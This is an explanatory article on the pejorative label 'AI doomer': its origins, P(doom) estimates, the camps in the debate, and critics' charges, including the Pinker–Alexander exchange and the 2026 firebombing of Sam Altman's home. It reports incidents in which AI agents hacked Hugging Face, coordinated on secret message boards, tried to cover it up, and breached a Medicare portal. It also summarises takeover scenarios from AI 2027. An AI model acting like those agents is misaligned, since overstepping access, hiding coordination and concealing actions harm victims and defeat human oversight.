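# The Label "AI Doomer": How the Public and Elites See People Who Warn About Advanced AI, and What the Label Costs Them

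## What is an AI doomer, and who gets called one?

"AI doomer" is a label, usually pejorative, for someone who warns that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but losing control of events for good. Writers on the subject call these outcomes existential risks. People began to use "doomer" this way around 2022, headline writers took it up the next year, and the word entered American party politics in September 2026.

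That month the news agency AFP published a guide to the camps in the AI debate, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The doomers it names include Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They also include Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. According to AFP, most doomers come from AI companies, universities, or both.

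Beyond the warning, these people agree on little. Amodei's company builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building them. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei told a podcast in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, he advised readers to "avoid doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. His opponents call him a doomer even though he criticizes doomers himself, which is possible only because the word covers several views.

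### Three views under one word

The mildest of these views is that extinction from AI is plausible enough to act on. Someone who holds it may put the chance at only a few percent but think that, with everybody's life at stake, this is enough to justify research money and rules, and perhaps even some delay. Many AI researchers and policy analysts hold this view, as do the heads of several large AI companies. In May 2023, hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and critics call both doomers.

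A much smaller group thinks extinction is very likely on the present course. It includes Yudkowsky, its best-known member, and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit he founded. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer, describes them as people who expect humanity to fail but think it should try anyway.

Hardly anyone who works on AI risk holds the view that the word "doomer" suggests, that catastrophe is inevitable and resisting it is a waste of effort. People who think nothing can help do not spend their careers lobbying for a treaty. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, said in a 2026 interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*, "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing." He puts the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at between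 60 and 90 percent, but at more than 90 percent if someone were to build such a system with today's methods. He explained that most of his hope comes from the possibility that nobody will.

Some evidence suggests that doomers have given up. On April Fools' Day 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that survival was unattainable and that people should work instead on helping humanity "die with slightly more dignity". In August 2025 *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, by Matteo Wong in The Atlantic, reported that doomers were drifting towards "a sort of fatalism". Nate Soares of MIRI told Wong that time had run out to put sufficient technological safeguards in place. But Soares was still warning people, which only makes sense if somebody can respond in some other way. Yudkowsky later published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes the catastrophe conditional on someone building the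 technology.

Some people still use "doomer" to mean a fatalist when they argue about AI risk. Amodei's essay defines doomerism partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". Stewart and Shapira both objected that their side does not hold the position he describes. Stewart added that nobody can answer Amodei because he names nobody. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. Stewart and Shapira have a point about the first half of the definition, but the second half concerns tone and habits of mind, and it could apply to a person however likely they think doom is.

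The label also tends to conflate how likely someone thinks catastrophe is with what they want done about it. Amodei runs an AI company even though he has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and someone who put it at 5 percent could still want a ban.

### P(doom)

People in this debate often state their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) means the probability of X. The term seems to have started as shorthand in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning more accurately. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Hinton and Bengio began to speak out.

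Estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously, even among people who have spent decades thinking about machine intelligence. Yudkowsky told a reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him, according to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01 percent, less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out.

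Part of the spread is real disagreement, and part comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" may or may not include outcomes short of extinction. Estimates also differ in whether they cover this century or all time, and in whether they assume that superintelligent AI arrives or allow for the chance that it never does. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of extinction. Hinton also has two numbers. His own impression is that the risk exceeds 50 percent, but he lowers his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent to account for the views of people who disagree with him. A newspaper could quote either man accurately and make him sound much more or less pessimistic, depending on which number it chose.

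For this reason some writers consider P(doom) close to useless as a measurement, and think that quoting a number mostly signals membership of a circle that takes the subject seriously. That seems too harsh for the extreme estimates, since no choice of definition will reconcile Yudkowsky with LeCun. But the criticism is fair for estimates in the middle, where a gap between 10 percent and 30 percent may only reflect a difference in wording.

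### Where the word came from

In the 2000s, "doomer" described people worried about oil. Peak oil was the theory that world oil production would soon reach its maximum and then decline, and many believers on internet forums expected industrial society to collapse as a result. Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (July 2006) urged readers not to adopt "the dogma of PO doomerism" without question. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, relayed a Toronto Star report about the "high priests of the doomer set", who expected a collapse like the one in Mad Max and a twenty-first century much like the eighteenth.

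Much of the later argument about AI had already appeared in the one about peak oil. Critics used religious language, and the people they were describing disliked the name. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, wrote that many in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label of doomer", though he granted that many of them, including him, had an apocalyptic bent. Even then, the word covered both people who had given up and people who stored food and refitted their houses. One former soldier who wrote survival advice told his fellow doomers to adopt a positive attitude.

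"Doomer" came to mean chiefly someone who has given up after September 2018, when users of the message board 4chan began to circulate a cartoon called the Doomer. It showed a man in his twenties, smoking and wearing a dark beanie, who had stopped trying. The character was one of several mocking caricatures whose names rhyme with "boomer". In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that the world could no longer avert climatic catastrophe, and "doomer" became a common name for people who shared his view. Some of their fiercest critics were climate scientists, including Michael Mann, who warned that such despair led to the same inaction as denying climate change outright.

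In climate politics, a doomer is typically someone who says it is too late, and people who want urgent action are the doomer's opponents. In AI, the people who want urgent action are the ones called doomers. The word still implies fatalism, as it did in its earlier uses, which largely explains why they keep having to deny that they have given up.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hostile uses of "doomer" in discussions of AI multiplied. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* listed the figures it held responsible for an "AI panic" and put Sam Altman first. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". TheWrap published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* in November 2023, a week after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Who counts as a doomer has changed over time. By 2026, AFP placed Altman in a cautious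 middle group rather than among the doomers, as someone who speaks of AI's dangers while still accelerating its development.

Before "doomer", the usual words were "alarmist" and "Luddite", the latter after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives an annual Luddite Award for the idea it considers the year's worst example of anti-technology thinking. In January 2016 it announced that the 2015 award had gone to "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse (ITIF, 2016). They had won 27 percent of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees, including campaigners against killer robots and states that had banned red-light cameras. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking for feeding the fear. He said they were pioneers of science and technology, and "of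 course not" Luddites themselves, but had given comfort to a neo-Luddite impulse in others, a distinction that the word "doomer" doesn't make.

"Alarmist" is still in use, at least in translation. The French edition of *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), a Euronews who's who, translated "doomers" as *alarmistes*. The Portuguese edition called them *céticos* (sceptics), which is nearly the opposite of what they are, since they tend to believe more firmly than most people that AI will become very powerful.

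### The camps

Four groups come up constantly in this debate, and outsiders often mix them up.

Most people called AI doomers belong to the field of AI safety. An AI safety advocate is anyone who argues publicly for research, rules or restraint to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whatever probability they give to catastrophe. Many so-called doomers prefer this term, according to a December 2025 MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. The field's own vocabulary has also shifted. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a researcher recalls a colleague recently saying that he only did alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), "not that crazy safety stuff". The researcher thinks the same colleague might have said the reverse five years earlier.

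AI ethics is a tradition of research and advocacy focused on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is one of its leading figures. People in this camp generally want regulation as much as the safety camp does, but they tend to think the industry exaggerates the speed of progress. Many of them regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can, as a science-fiction story that distracts from present victims. The two camps do not always disagree this sharply. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper*, from a European group that focuses on current harms, accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to AGI taking up an outsized share of the debate.

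Accelerationists hold that AI should develop faster and with few restrictions. AFP's guide names the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and puts Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the same camp. The use of "doomer" as an insult comes mostly from this camp.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much AI safety work. As Prospect magazine summarises his reasoning, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that countless people may live in the future and their welfare counts, so if AI has even a small chance of destroying that future, preventing this deserves as high a priority as fighting climate change. The argument rests on how much is at stake, so it doesn't require believing that doom is likely. MacAskill himself puts the chance at between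 1 and 10 percent. Many effective altruists work on other problems, such as malaria or farm animals, and people with no connection to the movement can share the worry about AI.

Alliances in the AI debate change with the question, so neither a line from optimists to pessimists nor a two-person television debate can show them. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* gives two examples, using "boosters" for accelerationists and their allies and "realists" for critics such as Gebru. Boosters think over-regulating AI is a bigger threat than under-regulating it, while doomers and realists disagree. But boosters side with doomers against the realists on whether AGI is likely within about five years. The researcher who wrote about "alignment" and "safety" noticed the same confusion among the camps themselves. The safety people would like to be friends with everyone, but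 the ethics people mistake them for accelerationists and the accelerationists mistake them for ethicists.

National security and commercial interests also shape who says what about AI, as Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) pointed out early on. The essay found that almost every public statement about AI reflected battles among factions.

### The quarrel over the name

In 2023, people in the AI safety community began to argue about whether anyone should use the word "doomer." The main objection was that it turns a belief into an identity. People can easily revise a forecast like "Given the evidence I have, I think this will probably go badly," but they defend claims about who they are, like "I'm a doomer." Critics also argued that beliefs about AI already cluster by friendship and workplace, so naming a cluster makes it easy for tribes to form, and people reason badly in tribes. Unlike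 "rationalist" and "effective altruist," which those groups chose for themselves and which stand for broad outlooks, "doomer" came from outside and refers to a single forecast.

The word is also vague. One critic of it had assumed that it meant a P(doom) above about 80 percent, then asked around at a party and found that people understood it in several different ways. The critic proposed saying "people who assign 80 percent or more to doom" instead, and welcomed the extra words because they discourage talking about people when one could be talking about arguments. For anyone who needed a shorter term, the critic suggested "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned".

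The most persuasive reply was that a movement spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme is going to have a name, and this one has no agreed alternative to offer. It used to be called "the AI safety community". Then Yudkowsky decided that "AI safety" had drifted towards safer and more fundable topics, and he campaigned to replace it with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on. Outsiders may now be told that "AI safety" refers to other people and that "doomer" is rude. Given that choice, one participant in the argument preferred the rude term to the inaccurate one. Others doubted that vocabulary mattered much, because they expected social media to divide people into tribes whatever words they used.

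None of the replacements is obviously better. "AI pessimist" fits Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender quite well, and both are harsh critics of talk about extinction. It fits Bengio less well. When LeCun called on scientists who "do not believe in AI extinction scenarios" to speak up, Bengio answered that the issue was prudence, not belief. "Safetyist" and "x-risk advocate" (x-risk is short for existential risk) have some currency, but a newspaper reader would need either term explained. Rob Bensinger proposed the most exact terms, though almost nobody uses them. People who put the risk below 2 percent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2 to 20 percent "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 percent "AGI-alarmed", and those above that "AGI-grim". On this scale Yudkowsky is grim and Amodei, at 25 percent, is alarmed.

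"Doomer" has also picked up some neutral uses. By 2023, staff at AI safety organisations in Berkeley were using it among themselves, without meaning it as an insult, for a cluster of beliefs of which pessimism was only one. Some people half-jokingly call themselves doomers. Stewart dislikes the term and tries not to spread it, but he sympathises with journalists who need a short name for an unfamiliar group, and he thinks that fighting it is "kind of a hopeless battle". Shapira, whose podcast is called Doom Debates and whose own P(doom) is about 50 percent, is happy to use the term because, he says, about three quarters of ordinary people nod along when he tells them that AI might go rogue and kill everybody. That is an impression from conversation about how people react to the idea, so it doesn't show how they react to a person whom someone else has called a doomer.

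## What do critics charge, and how do those called doomers reply?

People who call someone a doomer usually have one of five complaints. They may think that the prediction is far-fetched, that it helps AI companies sell their products, that rich donors are paying for it to get regulation, that it is a religion in disguise, or that it gets people hurt. Socialists tend to make the complaint about selling products, and venture capitalists the one about donors, so the critics are as mixed a group as the doomers.

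All five came up again in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and did not resign, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

### The claim is far-fetched

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has made this complaint since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him on how people arrive at such fears. He says they begin with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from there, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", without drawing on biology, psychology or the history of technology.

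Long chains of reasoning really are weaker than they seem. Suppose that extinction requires five things to go wrong, and that each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. At 50 percent a step, it falls to about 3 percent. But 3 percent is enough to worry the milder doomers, and this calculation covers only one route to disaster. To show that the risk is negligible, a critic has to find a very unlikely step or a great many steps.

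On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate because he was annoyed by Pinker's posts on X. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues paperclip-making so single-mindedly that it uses human bodies as raw material.

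He attacked the step about superintelligence. He argued that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals to dull people to clever people to machines, until it amounts to omniscience. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, a very clever computer could not develop a perfect plague by thought alone. It would need laboratories and time, and somebody might notice the work.

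Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument doesn't require omniscience. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He added that no one has a good argument for why progress should stop just short of that point.

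Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not count the trophies on a table after someone put two there and added another. Alexander expected bigger models to get past such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could count the trophies, and by the time Alexander wrote his letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations for fluid flow.

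Alexander addressed whether intelligence is a single thing by pointing to what psychologists call the *g* factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. AI models show it too. The models that translate best also write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without specific training in either.

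Alexander has a much stronger argument about progress, and Pinker's doubts look weaker now than when he raised them. But success in mathematics doesn't answer the point about experiments, because a machine can solve a mathematics problem without running any. And a machine that is cleverer than people might still have no reason to harm them, so the claim that it would have one needs its own defence.

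In late November, Pinker (2026) answered at great length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. Pinker noted that 2027, which the authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he granted that their median estimates were somewhat later. He also noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

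Pinker called such odds "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange. The criticism is fair, since nobody derives a figure like 30 percent from data. But it doesn't support the view that the scenarios are preposterous, because without data nobody can measure that the risk is tiny either.

Despite their heated debate, Robbins observed, Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. Their main disagreement seems to be about whether people will stay in charge. Pinker is reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control. A theory of intelligence won't settle this, because the answer depends on what companies and governments will do when a machine is useful and giving it more control is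 profitable.

The AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 make it harder to call the evidence thin, because AI agents did serious harm that nobody asked for. They don't show what far more capable systems would do. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the tech company Hugging Face and then tried to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) draws the opposite lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god.

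### They have cried wolf before

Some critics point to past alarms instead of addressing the argument. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a New York Times conference that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Kevin Roose, the columnist who was moderating, said AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem because companies keep releasing systems and the world hasn't ended.

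The historical evidence weighs against Guo. A writer from the safety camp looked for people who had thought trains would end the world and found none. Victorian doctors did speculate that speed and jolting could drive passengers mad, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. New Yorkers feared electricity partly because they had watched it kill John Feeks, a lineman whose body hung smouldering in the overhead wires for most of an hour. The doctors were wrong and the New Yorkers' fear was reasonable, but neither fear was about extinction.

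The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. But leading physicists had studied the idea and agreed there was nothing to worry about. AI researchers have given no such assurance, and some of the most cited among them share the fear about AI. The Y2K bug is a worse match than people suppose, because the warning was correct and people acted on it. Many systems stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000, but most kept working because programmers had spent over a decade fixing them.

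Past warnings of human extinction are also a poor guide to the risk, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Anyone who looks back over them will therefore find that all of them were false, whether the risk was zero or quite large.

Roose's complaint is harder to dismiss. The same writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none. The search was limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were on the writer's side. The replies did include some awkward cases. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if they were badly misaligned. Models already in public use had passed that threshold. Another reply alleged that the protest group Stop AI had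 once said any model above the same threshold could cause extinction, and had since taken the statement down.

Advocates can fairly say that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, just as setting a speed limit is not predicting a crash. But people who hear "existential risk" and then use the product without incident are bound to discount the next warning a little. Giving dates would help. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in five to twenty years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong until 2043. Yudkowsky refuses to give a date, so he can't be wrong about the timing, and a year without disaster never counts against him.

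### It is a sales pitch

Critics on the left usually complain that talk of extinction is good for business. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. The danger also gives the company a reason to keep building, since someone worse will build the product if conscientious people stop. Seymour also argues that the fantasy of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing, a claim that researchers had tested by experiment before his article appeared.

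Seymour doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

The science writer Philip Ball was more interested in why everyone believed them. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames the industry for cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He has a point about expertise, because knowing how to train a language model does not make a person an authority on how armies, governments or epidemics behave, and most extinction scenarios depend on those too.

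In reply to all these theories, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argued that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Others have lost money by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

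Alexander's best evidence is a 62-page document from October 2013 that records a discussion about the risk from superintelligence, in which Amodei and Yudkowsky took part. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. LeCun, by contrast, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

This is enough to refute the crude version of the theory, in which executives made up the danger to raise their share prices. It was always an odd theory, because businesses that spread fear usually spread it about somebody else's product. In the 1880s, for example, Thomas Edison was selling direct current, and he had animals publicly electrocuted with the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse.

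But Alexander's evidence of sincerity does not answer Seymour's argument, because Seymour never denied that the belief was sincere. A sincere belief can still help to raise money. Nobody has shown, though, that talking about extinction brings companies investment they would not otherwise get, and LeCun's company suggests that investors will fund AI without such talk.

Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers describe its behaviour *as if* it had goals because this helps them predict it. Doomers, he says, take this description literally and conclude that the model has real goals, which could generate new ones such as self-preservation.

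A system doesn't need an inner life to be dangerous. A chess program has no desires and still beats grandmasters. If a more general system reliably steers towards some outcome and gets round obstacles, it endangers anyone in its way. The risk therefore depends on whether training produces this kind of behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up secret message boards to plan the hack, which suggests that it can.

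### Rich donors are paying for it

Venture capitalists and their allies tend to argue that a few wealthy donors paid for a network of institutes, fellowships and campaigns, and that what looks like spontaneous alarm among experts is really a lobby. They add that the rules this lobby wants would favour the biggest AI companies, which can afford lawyers, audits and licences that start-ups can't. Economists call this regulatory capture. The phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which later became a political slogan, sums up this theory. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Tan wrote of an ideology "backed by billions".

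AI safety does have wealthy donors. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that its grants were helping pay the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, received cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million on paper from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Tan's "billions" may be about right for the donors' wealth, but the donors have not spent billions on lobbying, and much of what they spend goes to technical research.

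The standard reply is that the other side has money too. According to Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign fund that can raise unlimited sums) that opposes AI regulation and candidates who support it. The PAC also backed a law that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Brockman's donation is some evidence against the charge that regulation would benefit the big companies.

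That is strong evidence that incumbents as a group don't want these rules, though some of them might. Amodei has called for companies to coordinate to slow progress at the frontier, and a rule could help his company while hurting OpenAI or a newcomer.

Who the rules burden depends a lot on the details, especially how large a model has to be before they apply. The Future Society's threshold would have covered Llama 2, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, and its proposal would have required the withdrawal of models whose developers could not prove them trustworthy. Small companies that build on free models would have had good reason to object. But a rule that applies only to the handful of models that cost the most to train falls on the incumbents themselves.

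The source of a claim's funding doesn't change whether the claim is true, but it does affect how much weight to give to agreement. If ten institutes with the same donor all warn about AI, a listener has heard from fewer than ten independent sources. The same goes for ten politicians backed by the same super PAC.

### It is a religion

Critics compare AI doomers to a religious movement, with a founding teacher, a body of scripture and an expectation that the world will end. The fullest recent version of this complaint is *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), which Ian Duncan, a software engineer, wrote a week after Coxon resigned. It traces the history of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". Duncan accuses the community of having incubated "salvation stories", abusive experiments,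 race science and a fondness for autocracy. He thinks this history matters now that the community's alumni want the public to trust them about AI.

Comparing AI safety advocates to doomsday groups can be a serious criticism as well as an insult. Many groups have believed that the end was near, that only a small circle understood this, and that the circle's actions would bring either ruin or paradise. Every one that set a date was wrong. Members often relied on the group for friends, work and a sense of purpose, so they had a lot to lose by doubting its beliefs. Many AI safety advocates also live, work and socialise with people who share their beliefs. An outsider might reasonably suspect that they agree with one another for reasons other than the evidence.

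But all this is about how a belief spreads, which doesn't determine whether AI will kill people. A prediction can resemble a religious apocalypse and still be right. In 1900, a warning that a few men would soon be able to burn every large city on Earth within hours would have sounded like the Book of Revelation, but nuclear weapons have since made that possible.

If sounding religious were enough to refute the fear of superintelligence, it would also refute the optimists' hopes. Jacobin describes the fear as the dark side of the "singularity", the moment when AI starts to improve itself faster than anyone can follow. Enthusiasts look forward to that moment as the start of a new age, a hope at least as religious as the fear.

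The resemblance to a cult can make insiders' agreement count for less, so it helps to ask people who came to the question from outside. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building neural networks before they started warning about them, and most of the academics in the 2024 survey presumably didn't get their views from Yudkowsky. They may have read the same books, so they are not perfectly independent. Still, half of the researchers in the field share the concern without having joined the group, which makes a cult's influence an unlikely explanation.

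Duncan's point about trust is stronger than the rest of his case. Some members of this community want to advise governments on AI and help oversee the companies that build it. How they have treated people, and what else they believe, would matter for those jobs even if they were completely right about the risk.

### It gets people hurt

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (Associated Press, 2026), police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who had a jug of kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction"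 and threatened Altman. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, July 2026).

Critics quickly blamed the doomers for the attack, and Wright collected several of their statements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, connected the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" that he said "the Doomers" hold, and said that spreading such ideas has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the "logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Tan called it the predictable endpoint of an ideology.

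The suspect had only a slight connection to organised advocacy, but some accounts made it sound stronger. Tan described him as a member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) described him as "apparently a follower". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) ran under a headline that called him an "AI doomer".

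PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gave a much less dramatic account of the suspect's involvement with the group. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and had never attended an event.

PauseAI and the rest of the movement condemned the attack without reservation. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Stop AI, a separate group with a similar name, also condemned it and said that the suspect had never been a member.

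PauseAI also accused commentators of opportunism and argued that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because frightened people will look for something to do and, without petitions and protests, some will act alone. This is plausible but hard to test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a less defensive reply from someone who thought it wrong to blame the safety community. That person also said that arguments with such high stakes can seem to justify extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a constant effort.

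People who give that reply concede the strongest part of Lehane's complaint. If a few executives really are about to kill everyone, attacking them can look like self-defence. The document police found suggests its author thought this way, so in this case the ideas probably did have consequences. Even on those premises, killing Altman was a terrible plan. It would have left OpenAI, its rivals and all their computers in place, and discredited the people trying to stop them by law.

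It is also one case. Very many people have heard that AI might cause extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. People have also attacked or threatened others over AI for reasons other than extinction. A week before the fire at Altman's house, an armed attacker targeted the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff to punish what he considered a theft.

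Wright argued that writers are not morally responsible for crimes that they oppose and never meant to encourage. But he thought it fair to ask whether some ways of putting things make such crimes more likely, and said conscientious people will want to know. He added that the attacker may have had other grievances, such as rich men like Brockman paying to keep arguments like Yudkowsky's out of politics.

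If describing the danger is incitement, then many people are guilty of it, including Altman for his "lights out" remark. After the attack he asked everyone to calm the rhetoric, but he also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Lehane's complaint is a reason to choose words carefully and to keep saying that violence is wrong, but it is no reason to think that AI is safe, because a warning can be true even if repeating it is dangerous.

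### Arguing with the claim and arguing with the person

Pinker's case against superintelligence and Seymour's thermostat argument are about AI, and a reader could judge both without having heard of Yudkowsky. The complaints about sales, donors, religion and violence are about the people who give the warning, or about what happens when they give it. All four could be correct even if AI were about to kill everybody. The complaint about past false alarms falls in between, because it is about people but those alarms are also evidence of their judgement.

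Complaints about a speaker are still useful. Most of the public cannot check a technical argument about AI, so they have to decide whom to believe, and they can reasonably ask who pays the speaker and how the speaker's last prediction turned out. But if the answers are bad, the listener learns only to ignore that speaker and learns nothing about AI.

Pinker and Alexander agree that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, and each accuses the other of ignoring the difference. Pinker wrote that rationalists should not confuse the two. Alexander complained that Pinker had spent his time on social media saying, or boosting others who said, that doomers are only scared because they are male, or that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replied that he was puzzled by the accusation and had never called Alexander names.

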